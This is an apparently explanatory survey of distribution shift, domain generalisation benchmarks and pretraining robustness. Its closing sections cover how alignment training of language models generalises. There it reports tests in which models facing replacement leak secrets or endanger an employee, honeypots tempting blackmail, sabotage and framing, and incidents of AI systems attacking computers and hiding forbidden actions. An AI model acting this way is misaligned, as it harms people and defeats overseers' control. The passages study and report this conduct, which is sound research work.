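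| Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Classify objects, small DINOv2 model | Image style | Short description of the style | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| Classify objects, large DINOv2 model | Image style | Short description of the style | 96.1% | 96.3% |

The first result is striking, and group DRO, IRM and CORAL all stayed below 50% on the same task. Annotators often disagreed about the same sentence, so no predictor that sees only the sentence could match them all. But Zhu and colleagues do not state that the test annotators were absent from the training data. The profile lists about a dozen traits, including age, income, region and politics, which may be enough to identify an individual. If some annotators appeared in both sets, part of the gain comes from recognising them, which would not carry over to new annotators.

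The review task is a cleaner test because all 1,334 test reviewers were new. The gain was 1.2 points, about the same as the reported uncertainty in the pooled result. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%.

On images, one classifier should suit every style, so the theory predicts little benefit for large models. The gains did mostly shrink as models got larger, but the medium-sized DINOv3 model gained 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the small one.

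### When future domains are not drawn like past ones

All these guarantees, with or without metadata, apply only to new domains drawn from Π. Hospitals that share their records are often large and well funded, but the next user may be a rural clinic. If Π assigns zero probability to rural clinics, a guarantee for 95% of hospitals does not apply to them, just as a PAC bound does not apply to inputs that have zero probability under the training distribution.

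Partial coverage may not be enough either. If rural clinics make up 2% of Π, a model can fail at every one of them and still meet the 95% target. If rural clinics later grow to 40% of the model's users, it would fail for at least 40% of its users. The domains also need to be independent, because fifty hospitals in one chain, with the same equipment and admission rules, may provide little more information than one.

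Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (*Rural Readiness*, 2026) drop the assumption of random domains and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the new one. No fixed error guarantee is then possible, since the training domains could all be identical and the new one quite different. Instead, they take a class of rules and consider all those with error at most β in every training domain. In any new domain, the learner's error must be at most the highest error among these rules, plus a small tolerance.

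The guarantee depends on how well the training domains distinguish between rules. In the red pixel example, the animal-only rule and the XOR rule both make no training errors, so the learner may choose the XOR rule and be wrong on every yellow-pixel image. A training domain with yellow pixels would eliminate the XOR rule and make the guarantee useful.

If some rule has an error of at most α in all k training domains, with α < β, the learner needs about

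β/(β − α)² × k(d + log(1/δ))

labelled examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, where d is again the VC dimension. The factor k becomes 1/γ if the comparison also includes rules that exceed β in up to a fraction γ of the training domains. With 200 hospitals and γ = 10%, that is 20 times fewer examples. The guarantee is weaker, because it now allows for more rules that might fail at the new clinic.

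When domains are random, the same idea reduces the total number of labelled examples needed, for fixed tolerances, from about kd to about d. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. A hospital network could therefore collect far fewer records from each member, but it would still need as many members.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that, in the worst case, a learner given labelled patients from the new clinic still needs essentially as much training data as before, until the clinic's own sample is large enough to learn from by itself. A few hundred labelled patients are still enough to test a finished model.

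## What comparisons of methods have found

Researchers compare the remedies by training many methods on the same domains and testing them on a domain left out of training. In most of these comparisons, ERM on pooled data has done about as well as any other method. Either ERM is good enough for the shifts that occur in practice, or the tests seldom contain the kind of shift the other methods were designed for.

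### DomainBed

Before 2020, each new method came with its own network, datasets and tuning, so published results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, software that runs every method under the same conditions. The version published in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms, including ERM, and seven image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, with different colours or rotations in each domain. The other five contain more varied images. For example, PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at four locations.

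Each domain was used in turn as the test domain. Each algorithm was run with 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty. The study was repeated three times, and 58,000 networks were trained in total. The next table gives average accuracy on the test domains for ERM and five other methods, under three ways of choosing among the 20 settings.

| Method | Chosen on held-out data from the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on data from the test domain |
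|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points in the middle column, so the paper's best-known claim, that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, is true only of the first and last columns. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

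The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy on the five non-digit datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. This helps explain why ERM also matched the best published results, some of which came from smaller networks.

Some differences between datasets don't show in the averages. Nearly every method scores the same on the two digit datasets when settings are chosen using held-out data from the training domains. Without those datasets, CORAL's average lead over ERM grows from 0.9 to 1.3 points. IRM, V-REx and group DRO average less than ERM, and much of the gap comes from DomainNet, where they score about 34% and ERM scores 40.9%. Without DomainNet, V-REx and ERM both average about 71%.

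The near-tie also results partly from how the algorithms are designed. Many of them add a penalty to ERM, and tuning can set that penalty close to zero, which makes them nearly identical to ERM. These algorithms should seldom do much worse than ERM, so a tie is little evidence of whether the penalty is useful.

### Choosing settings without test data

In ordinary machine learning, a held-out sample from P shows which settings work best. Under a distribution shift, the modeller has no sample from Q, and each way of choosing settings relies on an assumption about Q:

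- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from all the training domains. It assumes that Q resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. It assumes that the test domain comes from the same population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled data from Q. DomainBed includes it only as a reference.

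The dust example shows how the first two validation methods can fail. Suppose the training hospitals have prescribing policies of c = 1 and c = 0.5, and the test hospital has c = −1. The modeller has to decide whether the model should use the sedative dose. The next table shows the squared-error risk that each method would give with unlimited data.

| Validation method | Exposure and dose | Exposure alone | Choice |
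|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 0.67 | 1 | Exposure and dose |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 0.72 | 1 | Exposure and dose |
| Test-domain | 2.89 | 1 | Exposure alone |

Leaving out a hospital doesn't help here, because the dose is informative in both training hospitals. Choosing the strength of an invariance penalty raises the same problem. If the penalty stops a model from using a shortcut, accuracy in the training domains falls, so validation on those domains will favour a weaker penalty.

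On Coloured MNIST, IRM averaged 52.0% accuracy and ERM 51.5% when settings were chosen on the training domains. The averages rose to 67.7% for IRM and 57.8% for ERM when settings were chosen on the test domain. IRM could therefore learn a much better predictor, but choosing settings on the training domains did not identify it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concludes that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings. I wouldn't add to that rule, but the paper's benchmark, DomainBed, has gaps.

 

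*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation does not mention pretrained weights. If a network was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, that collection may already include images like those in the "unseen" domain.

### Real shifts and newer benchmarks

DomainBed's creators questioned whether their datasets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply label a few cartoons. WILDS, a collection that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, uses shifts from actual applications:

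- Camelyon17 asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and tests on a hospital absent from training.
- iWildCam asks which animal is in a picture, and tests on cameras in new places.
- FMoW asks what a satellite image shows. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
- CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, compares accuracy across the demographic groups that comments mention.

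Earlier studies suggest that no proposed method consistently beats ERM on either DomainBed or WILDS, according to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

Other researchers have improved ERM, the baseline. ERM++, which Teterwak and colleagues published in 2025, also tunes the length of training, the starting weights and the regularisation. On five of DomainBed's datasets, it scored more than five points higher than earlier versions of ERM with the same 50-layer network. That is a larger gain than any algorithm achieved over ERM in DomainBed's own comparison.

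The most recent large comparison covers models that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced MMDG-Bench, which compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings using data from the training domains. The next table gives average accuracy on unseen domains for models trained on several domains. The last column is for a model trained on the test domain itself.

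| Task | Signals | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | Video, sound, motion | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | Video, sound, motion | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | Vibration, sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | Video, sound, text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

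Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, and say that ERM often matches or beats recent methods. In their results, the specialised methods did better than this description suggests. Picking the best of the eight methods after seeing the test results exaggerates the gain, but MOOSA and CMRF each had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of task and signals. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1 to 8 points.

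These gains may not come from handling the shift, because both methods try to stop one signal from dominating the others, which could improve a multimodal model even when P and Q are the same. The rankings also vary between tasks. A method called MBCD was best or nearly best on kitchen actions, but came last on motor faults, behind ERM.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models instead of methods. They trained over 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

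The line appears after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose a shift lowers every model's score by 0.5 on this scale. A model with 84% accuracy on P then has 69% on Q, and one with 98% on P has 93% on Q. All models lose accuracy, but a model that is better on P is still better on Q.

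The next table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on Q that the line explains.

| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
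| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the amount of training data, the length of training or model size moved models along the line but not off it. This is far more regular than the theory requires. The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues limits how far accuracy on Q can fall, but allows any pattern within that limit.

Many people took the result to mean that spurious features seldom do much harm in practice, since a model that gained accuracy on P by using a shortcut that failed on Q would fall below the line. The result also suggested a simple strategy: improve accuracy on P and let accuracy on Q follow. Miller and colleagues, however, said it was unclear whether this was the only way to improve accuracy on Q, or even the best one.

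They also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. Some artificial image corruptions, such as random noise, also broke the pattern.

D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy did not predict accuracy on corrupted images among 50 ImageNet networks. This finding is compatible with a linear relationship between the two accuracies. The networks' ordinary accuracies differed by only about 0.1 points, so such a relationship could explain very little of the variation in their accuracy on corrupted images.

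### How noisy labels can reverse the line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which models with higher accuracy on P have lower accuracy on Q. They used a version of FMoW in which the region of the world is a spurious clue to the label, added label noise with 50% probability, and trained more than 400 networks.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between accuracy on P and on Q |
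|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker |

The reversal therefore occurred only when the labels were noisy and the model fit the training data perfectly. Further experiments suggested that the spurious clue was also necessary. On Coloured MNIST, the relation changed from positive to negative as label noise increased.

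A model can fit wrong labels by using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. As in benign overfitting, the features used to fit these labels have little effect on the model's predictions under P, but a shift that moves many of them at once can change the prediction.

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Let k be the number of nuisance features it uses, and suppose their weights have sizes between τ and M. The shift adds independent noise of scale σ to each nuisance feature and pushes them, on average, against the classifier's weights by an amount γ. Let C be the highest score that the classifier gives any input. If C is at most kτγ, the shift flips a positive prediction with probability at least

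1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

If every nuisance weight is 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 1, the bound is 34% with 30 nuisance features and over 99.9% with 100.

More data can make this worse. At a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and a model must use more nuisance features to fit them. In linear simulations, enlarging a noisy training set raised accuracy on P but lowered it on Q.

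The FMoW experiment is extreme because few datasets have so many wrong labels, and stopping training early prevented the reversal. It shows that the line depends on how people train their models as well as on the shift.

### Do the benchmarks contain a harmful shift?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM does well on popular benchmarks because their shifts do not make spurious features harmful. They call such benchmarks misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on these features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

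An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words. The spurious relation must either reverse in the test domain or become weak enough compared with the noise.

The dust example shows why a small change in c is not enough for the causal model to beat ERM. For a model trained at a hospital with c = 1, using the dose still lowers the risk at a test hospital with c = 0.5. A benchmark would therefore favour ERM if its test hospital had c = 0.5, and the causal model if it had c = 0.

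Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then checked leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of a failure that these datasets may not reveal. In a collection of chest X-rays, many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

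They recommend using benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This makes sense for testing robustness to spurious features, but not for estimating how often such features cause problems. If most real shifts leave shortcuts useful, a representative collection of benchmarks will mostly show accuracy on the line. The absence of a line also does not prove that there is a harmful shortcut, because accuracy on Q could vary between models for other reasons, such as underspecification.

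Benchmarks designed to contain spurious features have a different problem, which is that the best method varies from one benchmark to another. Bell and colleagues measured the correlation between methods' results on pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.72 between CelebA and CivilComments, but only 0.38 between CelebA and Waterbirds, and −0.15 between Waterbirds and NICO++. A method that does best on one of these benchmarks may therefore do badly on another, and its average over all of them is little help in predicting how well it will do in a particular application.

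### Test examples on which better models do worse

A line fitted to accuracy on a whole test set can also hide failures on part of it. Suppose model A has 80% accuracy on P and model B has 90%, and the test set has two parts.

| Part of the test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of examples | 70% | 68% |
| The other quarter | 60% | 90% |
| All examples | 67.5% | 73.5% |

One model can be better than another overall but worse on most of the examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in real benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, records which test examples each of many models classifies correctly, then searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation, across models, with accuracy on P. They used up to 4,200 models per dataset and measured the final correlations on models that were not used in the search.

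The next table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
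| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. This was the only dataset in which such a subset covered more than half of the test examples.

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the results need controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The results also held when the search used one family of networks and the final test another, though the correlations changed in strength. Some of the selected subsets had recognisable features. Those from Terra Incognita tended to contain partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, whereas the excluded images looked more like the training data.

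Wrong test labels are another possible explanation, because an accurate model will disagree with a wrong label more often than a poor one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the correlation is close to zero on the examples that models misclassify most. This is weak evidence, because results vary little between models on examples that almost every model gets wrong.

Their tests of vision-language models, which were not trained specifically on these tasks, provide a better argument against wrong labels as the main cause. If wrong labels were the main cause, the vision-language models that were more accurate on P should also have been less accurate on the selected subsets. Instead, these models' accuracy on the subsets rose with their accuracy on P, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. This pattern is more consistent with a cause in something the other models learned from the training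 domains.

The correlations give the direction of the effect but not its size. A correlation of −0.60 could mean that the best models lose one percentage point or twenty on the subset.

### Is ERM enough?

The next table collects results for the main remedies, including several from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Shift tested | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Brain signals from a new session | Lower error than without weights on 5 of 14 data sets, higher on 1 | Sugiyama and colleagues |
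| Group DRO with group labels | Birds on mismatched backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, ERM 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO with domains as groups | DomainBed | 64.8%, ERM 66.6% | *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* |
| Causal features only | 16 tabular tasks in new domains | Less accurate than using all features | Nastl and Hardt |
| Anchor regression | New intensive-care databases | Better predictions, especially on the least similar databases | Londschien and colleagues |
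| IRM | DomainBed | 65.4%, ERM 66.6% | *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* |
| CORAL | DomainBed | 67.5%, ERM 66.6% | *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* |
| More training domains | Coloured MNIST with random colour agreement | ERM rises from 67.0% with 4 domains to 74.4% with 192 | Wang, Wu and Zhang |
| MOOSA | New domains with several signals | 1 to 8 points above ERM | Dong and colleagues |

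ERM is not sufficient in general, because it fails on Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds when a spurious relation reverses. The chest X-ray results suggest that similar failures occur in real medical data, where nobody designed the shortcut.

Unsuitable tests do not seem to be the only reason for ERM's good results. Even when the harmful shift is present, the specialised methods have so far beaten ERM mainly when given extra information. Group DRO needed group labels, and IRM's large advantage on Coloured MNIST in DomainBed appeared only when researchers used labels from the test domain to choose its settings.

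The tabular tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied are consistent with both readings. ERM did well on them, but Machlanski and colleagues found that the relation between the non-causal features and the label hardly changed between domains.

A more decisive test would compare methods with ERM on domains where a spurious relation is known to reverse or weaken sharply, with every method tuned on the training domains alone. The subsets from OODSelect could be a starting point, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend them for evaluating new methods. Because OODSelect chose those examples for being hard for accurate models, a fair comparison would also need fresh examples of the same kind.

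## Broad pretraining and the shifts that remain

The 50-layer networks in DomainBed were first trained on ImageNet photographs, a step called pretraining. The most common remedy for distribution shift is to take a network pretrained on a large, varied collection of data and adapt it to the task at hand. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the network's parameters, while a linear probe freezes the network and fits only a new final layer.

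### Covering Q, or learning features that transfer

Pretraining may work simply by widening P until it covers Q. If a fraction ε of the training data comes from Q, the density ratio of Q to the widened training distribution is at most 1/ε, however large it was before. If one image in a thousand comes from Q, a collection of 400 million contains 400,000 of them, which is plenty for ERM to learn from.

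Widening the training distribution can make a misspecified model less accurate on the original inputs. In the earlier example, a straight line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1] had a risk of 1.34 on [1, 2]. If the training inputs are instead uniform on [0, 2], the fitted line converges to y = 2x − 2/3. Its risk on [1, 2] falls to 0.09, but its risk on [0, 1] rises from 0.006 to 0.09. A quadratic avoids this trade-off because it can represent y = x² exactly, which is one reason why broad data and large models are used together.

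Pretraining may also produce features that work on kinds of input missing from the pretraining data. Suppose that data includes cars and landscapes with a yellow top-left pixel, but every cat and dog in it has a red one. A network could learn from the cars and landscapes that the pixel's colour is irrelevant. A final layer fitted to cats and dogs with a red pixel might then correctly classify those with a yellow pixel.

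To explain why pretrained features are useful, Zhai (2025) argues in *Contextures* that a network learns them from the association between an input and its context, such as an image's caption. Features that capture as much of this association as possible are optimal for any task compatible with the context. The association should be moderate, because a context unrelated to the input leaves nothing to learn, and one that determines the input completely gives no reason to prefer one feature over another. But most of the theory assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, so it explains transfer to new tasks better than transfer to new distributions. Zhai calls good generalisation under distribution shift extremely hard.

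### What made CLIP robust

The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class name that fits it best, without training on labelled examples of those classes.

Researchers collected the ImageNetV2 test set by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Most ImageNet models are about 12 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set, but CLIP models lose only about 6 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that no earlier algorithm had improved robustness on ImageNetV2, despite years of research.

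They measure the improvement by effective robustness, which is

accuracy on Q − β(accuracy on P),

where β gives the accuracy on Q that ordinary ImageNet models with the same accuracy on P would have. For example, if ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet have 63% on ImageNetV2, a model with 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that is merely better on both, and so lies further up the usual line, has none.

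Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and CLIP's contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image to its own text. Earlier work had ruled out size, since more data of the same kind only moves models along the line.

To test whether training on language makes models more robust, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs to this text and another to predict the usual class labels. The network trained on text was about as accurate under distribution shift as ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so language and the contrastive loss added little or no robustness when the images were the same.

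They also trained a network on 15 million captioned images without using the captions, then fine-tuned it on labels made by searching the captions for class names. This network had no language model but matched the accuracy of CLIP-style training. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use diverse images without labelling them by hand.

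The best caption-trained model in the comparison of text formats reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models as accurate as CLIP. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

Diverse data could help through either mechanism. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tried to separate them by removing training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images were. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models with matched performance.

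Near-copies of the test images therefore cannot explain CLIP's robustness on their own, but broader coverage of the test domains still might. The training data can contain many sketches even if none closely resembles a particular test sketch, and sketches are not a wholly new domain for a network trained on sketches of other objects.

### Did the pretrained weights already cover the test domain?

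The "unseen" domains in domain generalisation benchmarks may also resemble the pretraining images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* checked this by comparing linear probes, which rely more on the pretrained features, with fine-tuning, which relies more on the training domains.

The next table gives accuracy on test domains from two benchmarks, OfficeHome and PACS. The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections.

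| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

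The linear probe performs better than fine-tuning in the three domains closest to ImageNet and much worse in the most distant ones. This fits the suspicion that pretrained weights account for much of the performance when the test domain resembles ImageNet. But fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good, which would produce a similar pattern.

The paper recommends self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels, because the linear probe then no longer beats fine-tuning. With one such method on OfficeHome, the probe averaged 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%. I find this weaker evidence than the table, since fine-tuning would also win if the self-supervised features needed more adjustment, even if the pretraining images overlapped with the test domain just as much.

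### Small shifts that still do damage

Broad pretraining does not protect against every small shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) trained linear probes on CLIP's features using clean images of handwritten digits, then tested them on images with increasing random noise. On clean images, CLIP did as well as a network trained from scratch on the digits. With mild noise, it fell more than 40 percentage points behind.

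The likely reason is that noise of this kind is rare in CLIP's training data. On rotated images, which are probably more common there, the pretrained models were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles, and much better at large ones.

The study also used photographs of 15 kinds of bird from ImageNet. When the photographs were noisy or low-resolution, models pretrained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP, though CLIP had learned from far more images. ImageNet pretraining had included these kinds of bird, so the relevance of the data may have mattered more than its quantity.

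These experiments froze the pretrained network. Fitting the final layer to slightly noisy images as well as clean ones sometimes made the models much more robust, so a small amount of suitable data can help a lot when the modeller knows which shift to expect. However, Fang and colleagues describe a study of ordinary fine-tuning in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as training went on.

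### What language models add

Language models are the most extreme case of the widening strategy, but when one answers an unusual question correctly, outside researchers can seldom tell whether the answer was in its pretraining data. In controlled studies, researchers partly avoid this problem by training an existing model further on known data and choosing the test themselves. The results still depend on the original pretraining data, which remain unknown.

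Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, asked what can be guaranteed after such training. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, and rewarded it for answers that a program could check. For a model that is right or wrong on each problem, their bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected accuracy is at least

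measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √([C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)] / 2m),

where m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the size in bits of the change to the model's parameters.

The penalty in the bound depends only on the size of this change, not on the size of the whole model. With 456,285 maths problems, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, a change of 5,000 bits gives a penalty of about 7 percentage points. If the bound counted all four billion parameters at 16 bits each, the penalty would be about 250 times the highest possible accuracy.

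To make the change small enough, Zhu and colleagues first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a second, compact model to imitate it while changing very few numbers. Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the compact model's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below its own measured accuracy. These guarantees are much stronger than the classical bounds.

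But the guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. For any other distribution, the method needs labelled examples from it, just as the hospital needed labelled patients from Q. The guarantee also requires the original model to be fixed before the training problems are drawn. This condition fails if the model's pretraining data included those problems, which is possible for public datasets.

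The experimental evidence on how far such training transfers is also inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which the gains were fragile on unseen data, and another in which reinforcement learning generalised more broadly than training on example answers.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, controlled the shift more directly. They trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These conversations raise the same non-identification problem, because the preferences fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all.

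Before this training, each copy had learned from synthetic documents that explained the cheese preferences, one set in terms of affordability and the other in terms of American culture. After the training, the researchers tested the copies on subjects that the cheese conversations didn't cover. The copy that had learned about affordability preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had trained on the same cheese data, so the documents must have caused the difference.

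Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent finds information that it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The training examples were short conversations without any such situation. The next table shows how often two models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
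|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the intended conduct, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. The documents also reduced the number of example conversations needed to reach a given rate by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate of nearly zero without the documents. So the main benefit of the documents may be that fewer conversations are needed, at least on a test this easy to saturate.

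### When safety training meets new situations

Developers train language models to behave well in a limited set of scenarios, then deploy them in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in Anthropic's models using "honeypot" tests, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while in the honeypots the model had tools and could act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in coverage largely caused the misbehaviour. In situations that safety training had not covered, the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

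They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

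Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots could nearly eliminate misbehaviour on them, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice data gave the best overall result on an audit, although they were much less like the honeypots because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the advice format left the rate at 19%, barely below the starting point. The content of the answers seems to have mattered more than how closely the scenarios matched the test.

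In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Adding this variety looks more like widening P, while training on the advice and documents looks more like teaching the model something that transfers.

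Other results are more favourable to training against specific failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent worked against several benchmarks at once, which may have made it harder to succeed by doing well on one narrow test. The failures were well defined and easy to measure, so success on them does not show that training would prevent a failure nobody has described.

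Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey's view of generalisation is a judgement about many training efforts, not a measured failure rate. It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results because they chose to report their most successful methods.

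### How far the statistical comparison goes

Safety training has the same non-identification problem as the cat and dog classifier. A model that refuses blackmail in every training scenario may have learned a general principle or only how to respond to that kind of scenario, and more examples of the same kind will not distinguish between the two. A test that resembles the training data corresponds to a validation set from P, and Kutasov and colleagues' separate audits correspond to a held-out domain.

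The size of the shift also matters. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares most safety tests to showing a fork classifier a new fork of a familiar design. Using a chatbot to run important parts of the world would be a larger shift, more like showing the classifier a two-pronged wooden fork from below, through a glass table.

The theorems start with a distribution Q and a loss, but nobody can list the situations a deployed model will meet or give their probabilities. People may also disagree about the right action in some of them. The model's own actions affect what happens next, whereas a diagnosis usually leaves the next patient's readings unchanged.

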